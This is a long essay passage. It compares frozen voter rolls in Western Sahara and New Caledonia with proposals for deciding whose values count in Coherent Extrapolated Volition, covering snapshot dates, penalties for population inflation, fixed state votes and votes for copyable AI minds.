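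He also pointed out that the settlement plan had no way to enforce the result. If Polisario won, somebody would have to persuade Morocco to withdraw from land its army held, and if Morocco won, Polisario might go back to war. Even a voter list that everyone accepted wouldn't have solved this. The unwillingness to risk losing is therefore probably a better explanation for why the referendum never took place than the identification dispute, which explains why the effort took so long to fail.

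Baker brought the two sides together in London in May 2000, but neither offered a constructive way forward. By June 2001, Annan was urging talks on a different agreement, according to UN News' *Western Sahara* (2001). UN News' *Western Sahara* (2002) reports that he then gave the Security Council four options, including going ahead with the referendum plan without both sides' consent and discussing a division of the territory.

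### The end of the UN mission

Morocco proposed in 2007 that Western Sahara govern itself under Moroccan sovereignty. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025), the Security Council voted 11 to none, with three abstentions, on 31 October 2025 to make this proposal the basis for negotiations. Resolution 2797 still called for a solution providing for the self-determination of the territory's people, as Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025) noted before the vote.

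The talks made little progress. *De Mistura coloca la autonomía en el centro* (Observer, 2026), by a contributor to a pro-Sahrawi campaign site, relays press reports that the UN envoy, Staffan de Mistura, told the Council in October 2026 that the talks were blocked. He partly blamed Polisario's refusal to discuss Morocco's proposal in depth. His own approach also favoured autonomy but included an act of self-determination.

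On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed a US draft resolution that would have scaled back the UN's referendum mission and strengthened its support for Morocco's proposal, according to Reuters' *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). Russia's own draft, a one-year extension, won only three votes. The mission's mandate therefore expired the next day, more than 34 years after the referendum it was supposed to organise was due. Secretary-General António Guterres said the mission's departure didn't take away the people's right to self-determination, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026).

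*El Frente POLISARIO, dispuesto a negociar con Marruecos* (Observer, 2026) reports that Polisario is still willing to negotiate but considers the autonomy plan a failure. *How Rabat intends to capitalise on UN mission's withdrawal from Western Sahara* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that Morocco is seeking an agreement with Sahrawi representatives and wants the UN to remove Western Sahara from its list of non-self-governing territories.

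If the two sides ever agree to a vote on autonomy or independence, they will need a new voter list. Everyone still alive from Spain's 1974 census is now over 50, so a list limited to them would exclude all younger Sahrawis. Adding the children and grandchildren of those counted would fix that, but would also make the old disagreement about family ties matter much more than it did in 1992.

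## New Caledonia: an electorate frozen in 1998

The UN never held a vote using its voter list for Western Sahara. New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, has used restricted voter lists in three independence votes and six local elections. The restrictions helped end a violent conflict in the 1980s, but an attempt to loosen them set off another in 2024.

### Why Kanak parties feared being outvoted

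France annexed New Caledonia in 1853. The Kanak, its indigenous people, fell from about 51% of the population in 1956 to about 42% in 1976. Many newcomers came for work during a nickel boom, but the French government also had political reasons to want them there. In July 1972 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to the minister for overseas territories that, short of a world war, only a nationalist movement among the indigenous people could threaten French rule. He recommended mass immigration of French citizens to improve the balance between the communities.

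The letter doesn't show how many people moved because of this policy, since the mines would have attracted workers anyway. But it is unusually direct evidence that a government planned to outnumber a group through migration, and nobody has produced a comparable document for Sabah.

Conflict over independence grew violent in the 1980s. In 1988, after Kanak militants took gendarmes hostage on the island of Ouvéa and more than twenty people died, the two sides agreed to wait ten years before voting on independence. They also agreed to restrict who could vote, so that France couldn't win by sending more settlers.

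### Three electorates

By 1998 neither supporters nor opponents of independence wanted to risk an all-or-nothing vote, so they negotiated the Nouméa Accord. Under the accord, Paris would transfer powers to New Caledonia over about twenty years, and up to three referendums on independence would follow. The signatories included the FLNKS, an alliance of pro-independence parties, and the RPCR, the main party that wanted to stay in France.

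Agnès Canayer, a French senator, describes the resulting electorates in a report on a later bill (Canayer (2026), in *proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs dans le corps électoral*). The general roll covers French citizens registered in the territory, who vote in national, European and municipal elections. Voting in the independence referendums required a stronger tie, such as residence since 1988, Kanak customary civil status, or twenty years of continuous residence by the end of 2014.

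The provincial roll is the one people still fight over. Its voters elect three provincial assemblies, which supply the members of New Caledonia's Congress. Congress passes local laws and chooses the local government.

### A sliding rule or a fixed list

People on the general roll who can't vote in provincial elections go on a separate list called the annex. The accord gave people on the annex the provincial vote once they had lived in New Caledonia for ten years, but it was unclear whether "the annex" meant the list drawn up for a referendum on 8 November 1998 or a list that officials update every year.

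Someone who moved to New Caledonia in 1996 would qualify in 2006 under either reading. Someone who moved there in 2000 would qualify in 2010 under the updated list, known as the sliding rule, but never under the fixed list.

Nicolas Metzdorf, a New Caledonian member of the French parliament who wants a wider electorate, interviewed several signatories for *modification du corps électoral pour les élections au congrès* (2024). Roch Wamytan, who negotiated for the FLNKS, said his side had understood the list to be fixed and wouldn't have signed otherwise. He blamed clumsy drafting. RPCR signatories said they had agreed to a sliding rule. A 1998 government leaflet promised local citizenship to people with ten years' residence and didn't mention a cutoff.

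The accord's wording partly supports both sides. It sets no latest date of arrival, which favours the sliding rule. But it says it restricts the electorate as the 1988 agreements intended, and those agreements reserved provincial elections for the voters of 1988 and their descendants.

In March 1999 France's Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, chose the sliding rule because it departed less from equal suffrage. Parliament overruled it on 23 February 2007 by amending the constitution to specify the 1998 annex. Metzdorf objects that the amendment, unlike the earlier agreements, lacked local consensus.

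The amendment also applied the cutoff retroactively to people who had arrived between the end of 1998 and early 2007. When they moved, the Constitutional Council's ruling entitled them to vote after ten years. Someone who arrived in 1999 lost that right about two years before it would have taken effect.

### Py v. France

Two years before the freeze, in *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether ten years was too long to wait for a vote. Bruno Py, a law lecturer, had taken a post in New Caledonia in September 1995, and in 1999 officials refused to put him on the provincial roll.

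The court first decided that Congress was powerful enough to count as a legislature, so the European guarantee of free elections applied. It then accepted that France had a legitimate reason for requiring residence, because representatives of the local population had wanted to keep recent arrivals without strong ties from deciding the results.

But the judges thought ten years might be disproportionate. It was as long as two terms of Congress, and Py could be imprisoned for up to ten years under local laws he had no say in. In an earlier case from northern Italy, a four-year requirement had been acceptable.

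The court ruled unanimously that France had not violated Py's right to vote. It relied on a provision of the European Convention on Human Rights that lets states take account of "local requirements" in overseas territories. The court found that the residence rule had helped to calm a bloody conflict and that the arrangements were transitional, as part of a process of self-determination.

The court also relied on a 2002 opinion from the UN Human Rights Committee, which had accepted similar limits on who could vote in New Caledonia's referendums. That opinion gives weaker support for restricting the vote in provincial elections, because the committee called the criteria reasonable only if they applied "strictly and solely" to votes on self-determination.

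The judges didn't rule on whether France could freeze the electorate, though Christian Boyer, of a voting-rights association, complained to the broadcaster RNZ that their ruling left a freeze possible. Py had arrived before November 1998, so under either reading he could have voted after ten years if he had stayed. The court's emphasis on a transitional period makes a permanent ban on voting harder to defend.

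### How the excluded group grew

The table uses Metzdorf's figures up to 2023 and Canayer's for 2026. The last column gives the annex as a share of the general roll.

| Year | Provincial roll | Annex (excluded) | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 104,078 | 8,868 | 7.9% |
| 2009 | 135,250 | 18,208 | 11.9% |
| 2017 | 160,362 | 28,419 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 167,678 | 41,660 | 19.9% |
| 2023 | 178,374 | 42,595 | 19.3% |
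| April 2026 | 181,188 | 37,492 | 17.1% |

Metzdorf also puts the share of people excluded at nearly 24%, but he divides their number by the number of people who can vote instead of by the number registered.

The annex's jump of 13,241 in 2018 came largely from better registration, as officials signed up many people automatically before the first independence referendum. Most of those people must have lived in the territory already, so the earlier figures probably understate how many residents couldn't vote. The fall after 2023 may be due to people leaving after the 2024 riots.

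The freeze affected far more people than Parliament had expected. In 2007, forecasters estimated that it would keep 8,327 people off the roll by 2019. In 2023, the French High Commission estimated that admitting everyone born in New Caledonia or resident for ten years would add 25,709 people to the roll. The 2023 estimate covers a later year and includes people born there, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast was clearly much too low.

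The freeze also began to exclude Kanak. The rules admit the children of people who could vote in 1998, but not their grandchildren. A Kanak born in 2007 to parents who were fifteen in 1998 therefore can't qualify through them. By April 2026 the annex included 10,575 people born in New Caledonia, 4,145 of whom had customary civil status, which only Kanak hold.

The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on law, warned in December 2023 that the provincial electorate would eventually die out under these rules. It concluded that the signatories couldn't have meant the rules to last indefinitely. The accord covered twenty years, about one generation, so its drafters had little need to consider the original voters' grandchildren.

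### Who has a right to decide

Kanak parties argue that a colonised people can't determine its own future if the colonial power chooses how many other people vote. The fixed list prevents a government from adding voters by moving people in, whenever they arrive. A sliding rule that requires ten years' residence would stop it from bringing in voters just before an election, but the government could still settle people there and wait ten years for them to qualify.

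Long-term residents answer that they pay taxes and live under laws they have no part in making. Raphaël Romano, president of the association Un cœur, une voix ("One heart, one voice"), has lived in New Caledonia since 1999 and still can't vote in provincial elections. He told Metzdorf that he had passed this "defect" on to his children, who were born there. He also pointed out that more people were leaving the territory than arriving, which makes a new wave of settlers seem less likely.

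The Kanak argument is strongest for a referendum on independence, because a territory can rarely undo the result. It is weaker for an election that decides local taxes. Someone who moved for work also isn't responsible for what Messmer planned in 1972. But the two kinds of vote are hard to separate, because a third of Congress could call the second and third referendums, and the politicians who win provincial elections negotiate the territory's future.

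Those referendums deepened the dispute over whether the transition had ended. Voters rejected independence by 56.7% to 43.3% in 2018 and by 53.3% to 46.7%, or about 10,000 votes, in 2020. More than 30,000 people on the general roll couldn't vote in 2020. Most of them probably opposed independence, so the restricted roll likely made the result closer.

The FLNKS boycotted the third referendum in December 2021 because France refused to postpone it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Turnout fell to 43.9%, and 96.5% voted against independence. Loyalists, who want New Caledonia to remain part of France, concluded that the process was complete and that ordinary voting rights should return. Pro-independence parties said that a vote most Kanak had boycotted could not complete it.

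Dominique de Villepin, prime minister in 2007, had told parliament that the freeze would cover only the provincial elections of 2009 and possibly 2014. But the amendment, unlike India's freeze on parliamentary seats, had no end date, and the 2019 election used the frozen roll too. Loyalists could therefore cite a promise that the freeze was temporary, and its defenders could answer with the text of the constitution.

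### The 2024 bill and the riots

In 2024 the French government proposed a constitutional amendment to return to a sliding rule. The amendment would have given the provincial vote to everyone born in New Caledonia and to French citizens who had lived there continuously for ten years. The Senate passed it on 2 April and the lower house on 14 May.

Metzdorf denies that the government was forcing the change through, noting that the bill would have lapsed if the local parties had reached their own agreement. But this condition gave loyalists less reason to compromise, because they would get most of what they wanted if talks failed.

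Protests turned into riots as the lower house prepared to vote. Fourteen people died and the damage exceeded two billion euros, according to Decloitre (2025). He reports that opponents expected the bill to add about 12,000 voters and dilute the Kanak vote. The High Commission estimated more than twice as many new voters, equal to 14% of the existing roll.

The government abandoned the amendment. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of parliament, later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the bill had triggered the uprising, but that an agreement to open the electorate was still possible. He mainly objected to Paris changing the rules without Kanak consent, much as loyalists had objected in 2007.

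### From Bougival to the 2026 election

Negotiators signed a new agreement at Bougival, near Paris, on 12 July 2025. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality and wider powers. In the next provincial election, it would have let people vote if they were born in the territory or had lived there for at least fifteen years. In later elections, people could also have qualified through the new nationality, which would have been open to residents of ten years who met integration conditions and to some spouses. The FLNKS soon rejected the deal and said its negotiators had no mandate to sign it.

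That September the Constitutional Council upheld the frozen roll in a case brought by Romano's association. It reasoned that parliament had knowingly written the exception into the constitution without setting an end date. It also acknowledged that the excluded share had grown significantly and said lawmakers could soften the rule. Sénateurs CRCE (2025), a left-wing group in the Senate, welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the restriction had no time limit.

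The Bougival process collapsed on 2 April 2026, when the lower house rejected the constitutional bill. Provincial elections were already two years late, and the Constitutional Council had ruled out any delay beyond 28 June. Parliament therefore made a smaller change by organic law, which ranks below the constitution but above ordinary laws. The change automatically added 10,575 people born in New Caledonia to the provincial roll.

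Congress had backed the change by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. Loyalists supported it but wanted to admit long-term residents as well. Tjibaou's party, the Union calédonienne, opposed making the change separately from a wider settlement. Canayer notes, however, that opponents of the change had accepted people born in the territory as referendum voters in 2017. Adding spouses was much more divisive. Philippe Gomès, a moderate who personally supports adding them, warned that it could cause "a new insurrection".

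The Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026) reported a final roll of 192,584 voters, including 127,474 in the South, where most loyalists live. The South has 66% of the voters but elects only 32 of the 54 members of Congress, or 59%, because the accord fixed each province's seats. The fixed seats give the mostly Kanak North and Loyalty Islands some protection even if the roll grows.

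The election, the first since 2019, went ahead. Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an article in a Basque nationalist weekly, describes hardened positions on both sides but also room for a "third way". The UPM, a pro-independence party that has left the FLNKS, considers Bougival finished but wants to keep its proposals for a state and a nationality in future talks, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026).

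In November 2026 the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume those talks before the French president's term ends, Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reported. France is due to elect a new president in April and May 2027.

Moutchou also mentioned further changes to the organic law, which wouldn't require another constitutional amendment. If nobody else joined or left the annex, about 27,000 people remained on it after the May reform. They make up roughly 12% of registered voters, still a larger share than in 1998. Georges Naturel, the senator who proposed the reform, thinks admitting even the spouses among them would require changing the constitution.

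## Rules that would make inflation pointless

New Caledonia's frozen roll stopped France from gaining provincial votes by sending settlers, but it also came to exclude Kanak who were born too late. The rules for a count of all humanity would likewise have to remove the reward for adding people without taking influence from people who had done nothing wrong.

### How much notice to give

The country of 100 million from the earlier example has 1.5 million births a year and makes up 1.205% of a world of 8.3 billion. Suppose it can double its births for as long as it likes, which Romania could not. If organisers announce a count one month ahead, babies conceived after the announcement will be born too late to be counted. Doctors could induce labour early, but the country has only about 4,100 births a day, so bringing them all forward by two weeks would add about 58,000 people and raise its share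 by 0.0007 percentage points.

If the organisers give nearly six years' notice, the country has time for 7.5 million extra children, and its share rises to 1.294%. With nearly 21 years' notice, it could add 30 million and reach 1.561%. Each further year of notice adds about 0.018 percentage points.

A date announced at short notice therefore works well against births. It does little against paperwork, since a government can naturalise a large group with a single decree, as Lebanon did. It does nothing against Dr. Evil, who needed only a week to make his copies. It also works less well if governments expect a surprise, just as airdrop farmers prepared accounts months before Arbitrum's snapshot without knowing the date. A government could keep births high while it waited, but it would have to bear that burden for the whole wait, whereas if it knew the date it could stop as soon as the count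 was over.

Surprise also depends on secrecy. One reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested carrying out CEV in secret and telling the public later, but admitted they would distrust any organisation that did so. That distrust is reasonable, because anyone who knows the date can tip off a friendly government.

A pre-committed date, which organisers announce in advance and commit to keeping, avoids this problem. Anyone can check that the organisers kept to it, and every country gets the same notice. But some countries can make more use of the time than others. Imagine two countries of 100 million people, one with 20 million women of childbearing age and the other with 10 million. If each persuades one woman in ten to have an extra child, the younger country adds two million people and the older one adds one million. A long wait would also favour governments that are willing to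 use force.

A retroactive date is already past when organisers announce it. If they count only people who were alive five years earlier, they exclude the country's 7.5 million extra children, but also the 7.5 million it would have had anyway. None of these children chose to be part of the plan, and half would have no connection with it.

A date in the past would also shift influence between groups that never tried to inflate their numbers. In India, for example, Uttar Pradesh has a much younger population than Tamil Nadu. A 2011 count that included only people who were alive eighteen years earlier would have raised Tamil Nadu's weight relative to Uttar Pradesh by about a quarter. Organisers who knew such figures could pick the year that suited them, much as India's failed bill of April 2026 would have let parliament pick a census.

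If the organisers announced that the count would include everyone alive that same day, governments would have no time to respond and the organisers could not choose among past years. But if the AI arrived twenty years later, the count would leave out everyone under twenty.

### Counting only people who were alive in 2004

In the 2010 discussion, a commenter called Alexandros suggested using the population as of 2004, when CEV was first proposed. Nobody could have had children before then to influence the plan, because it didn't exist yet. The rule would also be easy to apply to living people, because it depends only on their age. UN officials using Spain's 1974 census of Western Sahara had the much harder job of deciding who belonged to the territory.

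When Alexandros wrote, the rule would have left out children under about six. In late 2026 it would leave out nearly everyone under 22, or roughly a third of humanity.

Another reader objected that any past date rewards the groups that grew before it. The population of 2000 would favour groups that had grown quickly since 1900, and the population of 1900 would favour groups that grew earlier. The reader asked why Dr. Evil's gains were any less legitimate than those groups' gains. In New Caledonia, for example, using the population of 1976 would reward immigration that a French prime minister had recommended as a way to outnumber the Kanak.

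The objection shows that no past population is a neutral starting point. A 2004 date would still prevent inflation, because nothing anyone does now can change who was alive then, but it would not repair older injustices.

Gunnar_Zarncke, another commenter, answered that Dr. Evil's gains were different because he had made them on purpose, and that the AI should ignore any change in numbers that people caused deliberately, whether by copying themselves, using birth control or committing murder.

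A commenter called Jiro replied that Rome had wiped out the Carthaginians on purpose, so this rule would require adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the count, which nobody was proposing. Moral theories about populations start from the people who survived past mass killings. Jiro asked why a population that grew through mass uploading isn't acceptable for CEV if one that shrank through mass murder is.

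Gunnar_Zarncke then narrowed the rule to changes that people make in order to influence CEV, which Rome wasn't trying to do. He added that people collectively forgive old crimes after enough time has passed. The narrower rule is consistent, but it deals only with incentives and doesn't correct past wrongs. The point about memory is weaker, because people can forget a crime without forgiving it, and a rule based on memory would reward killers who destroyed the evidence.

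Judging intentions would also be difficult, even for an AI that could model everyone's mind and might understand a minister's motives better than any court. Motives are often mixed. Chandrababu Naidu, for example, seems to have wanted more children in Andhra Pradesh mainly because its population was ageing, and partly because of parliamentary seats. A government could also pay for births without telling parents why, so the parents' own intentions would be innocent. If the AI ignored those children anyway, they would lose their say because of a politician's motives.

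### Reducing the number of rivals

A group can also increase its share by reducing everyone else's numbers. One commenter pointed out that Dr. Evil could kill everyone who disagreed with him. Evan Hubinger has described a less violent version, in which people try to extend the lives of only those whose values they like.

If a group with share s of a population of N loses nobody while the rest of the population loses r people, the group gains:

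sN / (N − r) − s = sr / (N − r)

A small group gains very little from each person lost elsewhere. The rest of the world would have to lose 572 million people to help the country of 100 million as much as 7.5 million births would. But for a bloc that already includes half of humanity, or a coalition just short of a majority, one fewer rival helps about as much as one more member.

One reader replied to Hubinger that war and murder can already change who is alive, and that evil people already have reasons to use them. This is a good answer for small countries, which would gain almost nothing extra from a count, but it is less reassuring for two large and nearly equal blocs.

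An earlier date doesn't solve this problem if the AI counts only people who have survived since then. Alexandros noted that going back to the original population could make killing and copying useless. But the AI would have to reconstruct the thoughts and memories of people who had died.

A rule could go further and count everyone who has ever lived. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative ideas about living alongside conscious software, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that past generations might deserve an equal share of humanity's future resources. If past generations also had a say in CEV, and about 100 billion people have ever lived, 7.5 million births would raise the country's share by only about 0.0075 percentage points instead of 0.089. Killing people would gain it nothing, because the dead would still count. But most of the dead left no record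 of what they wanted, so the AI would have very little to extrapolate from.

### Punishing people who copy themselves

The blogger Scott Alexander initially defended CEV against Dr. Evil. He argued that if most conscious beings really are copies of Dr. Evil, it becomes important to give them what they want, but that letting someone make those copies is bad for everybody else. He concluded that the AI should commit itself to killing all the copies of anyone who makes a trillion of them. Anyone who understood the AI's program would know this in advance and would have no reason to make the copies.

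Wei Dai asked whose wishes this policy was supposed to satisfy. Once the copies held 99% of the weight, an AI that tried to satisfy everyone would have no reason to kill them. Alexander agreed and withdrew the idea. He wrote that the AI might commit itself to stopping later attempts but wouldn't punish one that had already succeeded.

Someone must set the penalty before the inflation happens, and the AI must keep to it even if the enlarged population would reject it. Before Dr. Evil starts copying himself, about seven billion people would support the penalty and one would oppose it, but a week later a trillion would oppose it. A penalty therefore can't replace a snapshot date, because someone must still decide which earlier population was entitled to set the rule.

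The penalty could be much milder than death. In *evhub's shortform*, Hubinger started a discussion about how to divide resources after a superintelligence arrives. One reader proposed that everyone start with an equal share of influence and that people who endanger the world lose part of theirs. Nobody's share would fall below zero, so the AI would never set out to make anyone's life worse. Another reader replied that the penalty should depend on what people had good reason to believe when they acted, so that it didn't reward overconfidence.

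The same approach could apply to inflation. Suppose that if the AI catches the country, it ignores the 7.5 million added people and also takes away part of the country's original 1.205% share. If the chance of getting caught is one half, a penalty of about 7.4% of the original share cancels the expected gain. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be about two-thirds of the original share. If the chance is below about 7%, even losing the whole share wouldn't deter a government that cares only about its expected share.

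A baby boom is easy to detect, so a small penalty might work, but the penalty would fall on the wrong people. Under a rule like this, Romanian women whom a state decree had forced to bear children would also have lost influence.

### Letting older people admit younger ones

Blueberry, who had suggested counting hours of experience, also proposed running CEV in rounds. The first round would include only adults born before about 2005 and would exclude uploads, copies and anyone conceived with medical help. After extrapolation, these people would decide whom to admit next.

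Blueberry argued that leaving someone out is a much smaller mistake than letting the wrong people in. The AI can admit a wrongly excluded person in the next round, but ten trillion wrongly included copies would outvote everyone who wanted to remove them.

NancyLebovitz, another commenter, thought excluding people conceived through IVF would encourage prejudice. She suggested requiring gestation in a human womb would be enough to prevent mass production. Blueberry replied that the first group would soon admit anyone it had unfairly left out. The IVF rule would add very little protection, because the cutoff already excludes everyone conceived after 2005 by any method.

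NancyLebovitz also pointed out that children may know things about children's needs that adults have forgotten. Blueberry answered that extrapolated adults would remember more. Even if so, the younger third of humanity would still depend on everyone else's goodwill. There is some reason to trust older people, since so many are parents and grandparents.

### What later children are owed

Gunnar_Zarncke compared CEV to the will of a rich person who leaves a fortune to every living heir. An heir who kills another after the rich person's death usually loses their own share, but an heir who killed another before it still inherits unless the will says otherwise. Children born later might take part of their parents' share, as with an ordinary inheritance, or benefit equally, as with a family trust.

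Extra births would be pointless if children shared their parents' influence, as in an ordinary inheritance. If a couple had four children after the snapshot, the six of them would divide two people's influence, so each would have one-third of a person's influence. The country of 100 million would keep 1.205% of the total influence however many children it had. But children from large families would have less influence than only children, even though none of them chose the size of their family.

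The family trust would treat the children equally, but then each birth would again add to the family's total weight. No rule can both give every later child full and equal weight and stop the group that had them from gaining influence.

Hubinger worries that dividing everything among people alive now would create a "tyranny of the present". In the discussion on his page, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that this makes perfect sense. She argued that people who want to help future generations can use their own share to do it, and shouldn't demand that others contribute too.

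Hubinger asked Kosoy to imagine choosing a rule behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing whether she would be born early or late. He argued that nobody in that position would want to give everything to the early people. Kosoy saw no reason to accept the exercise, because later people might differ from present ones in important ways. She added that if there were a good argument for sharing with them, a superintelligent AI acting on her behalf would find it.

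Her argument is more convincing for people who might live in a thousand years than for a baby born the day after the snapshot. That baby may well be alive when the AI takes over and will have to live with the result. Hubinger's critics also point out that the people counted would care about later children, so CEV would take those children's interests into account. Most children could probably rely on this, but they would depend on other people's goodwill instead of having a say of their own.

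Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, considered distributing rights to space resources equally among everyone alive in 2023. He thought this might achieve only a fifth or a tenth as much value as the best approach, but didn't think it would clearly be a catastrophe.

Kosoy also doubted that people would race to have children who shared their values, because too little time was left before superintelligence. With more time, she thought, people could agree to avoid a wasteful race. The slow growth in the country of 100 million supports her view about births, but making copies would take far less time.

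### Fixed votes for states

Fixed shares of the vote would remove a state's reward for growing, whatever the date. In January 2026, Forethought proposed giving each member a fixed number of votes in an international project to build AGI. A coalition of democratic countries would run the project, which Forethought thinks could turn into a world government.

Larger countries would get more votes. With one vote per country, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought also thinks the United States would be more likely to join if votes reflected population.

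Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very disproportionate. If one country's population grew tenfold after AGI while the others stayed the same size, each of its citizens would have a tenth of their original influence. India's seat freeze has already made a resident of Bihar count for much less than a resident of Kerala, even though population growth there has been far slower than in this example.

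Forethought would make the arrangement temporary and require the members to renegotiate it after a set number of years, to give people time to design something better. It cites the satellite organisation Intelsat as a precedent. But the renegotiation would create another date to prepare for. If governments expected the new votes to follow population, they would want to increase their populations before the talks. If they agreed to ignore all growth since the start, the votes would drift further out of proportion to population.

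Fixed votes also give a state no reason to kill people in other states, unless it could destroy one of them entirely and take over some of its votes.

A reader replied to Forethought that groups inside a democracy could still compete by growing. People often agree more with some foreigners than with their opponents at home, so they might treat national elections as a way to influence the global project.

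Suppose a country of 100 million has a fixed 10% of the project's votes, and its governing party casts them all. One party has 55 million supporters and the other has 45 million. If the smaller party adds slightly more than 10 million people, it gains control of all 10%. If votes were instead weighted per person in a world of a billion people, the same growth would raise the party's share only from 4.5% to about 5.4%. Fixing each country's votes could therefore reduce competition between countries but make competition within them much more rewarding.

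The country could also fix each party's share, as Lebanon does for its religious communities. But people change parties more easily than they change religions, and Lebanon's communities still found reasons to add members.

### Votes for minds that anyone can copy

Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They also argue that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But the same status doesn't always entitle them to the same treatment. If someone illegally made a huge number of copies, for example, the law might limit the copies' political power.

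Excluding illegally made copies would remove the reward for making them, and it would avoid the difficult question of how similar two minds must be before the AI merges them. But it would penalize the copies for a crime they didn't commit, and a government that wanted more supporters could make its own copies legal.

To enforce such a law, officials would need to know what was happening inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. The inspector's program could be public, so anyone could check how it worked.

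*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, considers elections in which AIs can vote. Raising a human is expensive, and parents have little control over their children's detailed political views. AIs are cheaper to produce, and makers can adjust their AIs' preferences. If every AI had one vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could win the election by producing enough AIs that vote their way.

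The first suggestion is to deny votes to AIs that exist to carry out a particular person's wishes, because their votes would duplicate that person's own. If AIs had preferences of their own, the law could limit how many of them could be created or cap their combined share of the vote.

If AIs' combined share of the vote were capped at 20%, they could never outvote humans by themselves, however many there were. But someone who made nine-tenths of the AIs and gave them all the same views would still influence 18% of the vote. The cap would limit the damage, but people would still compete to make more AIs and win a larger part of the 20%.

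Goldstein and Salib also suggest requiring that new AIs' political views vary randomly. As with births, the maker gains nothing if the new minds are no more likely than the existing population to support the maker's side. Unlike a cap, this rule would let the new minds vote with full weight.

The difficulty is deciding which views to vary and how to measure the existing mix. Another option, from Goldstein and Salib, is to give every new AI basic liberal values. Many people would approve of that, but it would help one political side by design.

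They expect everyone to prefer rules against this kind of manipulation, because manipulation would be costly and uncertain to succeed, and could destroy the benefits of democracy. They would also put many of the rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Their argument is strongest before anyone knows who would win. A company with far more computing power than its rivals would have much less reason to agree to the rules.

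### Deciding what counts as human first

Hubinger's preferred solution would make the number of living people irrelevant to the final result. The AI would first run CEV on living people, but only to decide which possible minds count as human. It would then run CEV on all of those possible humans to find out what to do.

New babies and copies would add nothing at the second stage, because the class would already include minds like theirs. Killing people wouldn't remove them from the class. The result would also depend less on luck, such as who had recently died or was about to be born.

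Under the proposal, living people would choose the definition of "human". This partly answers Wei Dai's worry that designers could get any result they wanted by choosing a convenient definition. But a cheater could then target the first stage, when the definition is chosen. A trillion copies of Dr. Evil would have 99% of the influence over the definition and could decide that only people very much like him were human. So the first stage would still need a snapshot date or some other protection.

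The second stage also has problems. MugaSofer, a commenter on Wei Dai's story, argued that for every possible human mind there is another that wants exactly the opposite. If the class included both, their wishes might cancel out. The definition could exclude minds with very strange values, but then whoever wrote it would be choosing values before the AI had extrapolated anyone's.

Another approach would include every possible mind within the range spanned by living people. If three people's views lie at 2, 5 and 9 on a scale, the range is 2–9, and adding a trillion copies of the person at 9 doesn't change it. But killing the person at 2 would narrow it to 5–9, and creating one person at 30 would instead widen it to 2–30. Dr. Evil could therefore have more effect by creating one very unusual mind than by making a trillion copies.

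Hubinger acknowledges that ordinary CEV might lead to his two-stage procedure anyway, if that is what people would want after reflection. He still prefers to commit to it beforehand, to remove the incentive to manipulate who is alive.

One reader thought it would be safer to leave the question to CEV itself. The AI could start with roughly everyone above a certain stage of development at a particular moment, then let their extrapolated volitions expand or shrink the group. The reader argued that people already have plenty of ordinary reasons to seek power, and that locking in a procedure a powerful group disliked would give that group another reason to seize power before the AI started.

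Whether locking in the procedure early prevents manipulation depends on how hard the procedure would be to overturn. If everyone expects it to survive, no one has a reason to manipulate the population, but if some governments think they can replace it, locking it in early just gives them longer to plan.

Another reader proposed the simpler rule of including everyone alive at an exact time on an exact date. This may be necessary in practice, because the calculation might never finish if the AI had to restart whenever someone was born or died. But the rule leaves open how far ahead to announce the date and what to do about children born a minute later.

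A more pessimistic reader doubted that any procedure could prevent a fight. If people's values diverged as they became more intelligent, it would always matter who carried out CEV and how.

### Who could hold the builders to a date

Anyone can announce a snapshot date, but only the people who control the AI can apply it, and they may not want to count people at all. AlexMennen, another commenter on Wei Dai's story, argued that the builder should have the AI follow the builder's own values. A builder who was tempted to include all of humanity must care about other people, so the result should be much the same. Another commenter, Roko, replied that nobody knows how much people's extrapolated wishes would differ. Having the AI follow its builder's values would make inflation pointless, but it would greatly increase the reward for being the builder.

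Even organisers who want a count may change the date. India's parliament extended its seat freeze, and Arbitrum's organisers replaced their first snapshot with a later one. A government would take this into account. If it thought there was an even chance that the builders would abandon an old date and count everyone alive, 7.5 million extra births would still add about 0.045 points on average, half of the full gain.

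Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements, could one day make promises much harder to break. Two rivals could build one together so that both understood how it worked, or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. Either method could fail, because one side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find, or the less skilled side might be unable to build a good enough bot.

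Many of these bots would need to be at least as capable as a human, so they would probably arrive at about the same time as the AI they were supposed to restrain. That would be too late to reassure a government deciding on its birth policy years earlier. Until then, keeping to a date would depend on ordinary laws and treaties, and on whether the builders cared about their reputation.

Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them. This makes a good promise harder to design. Governments won't believe in a date that later builders can easily change, but if nobody can change it, one careless decision could exclude later children forever.

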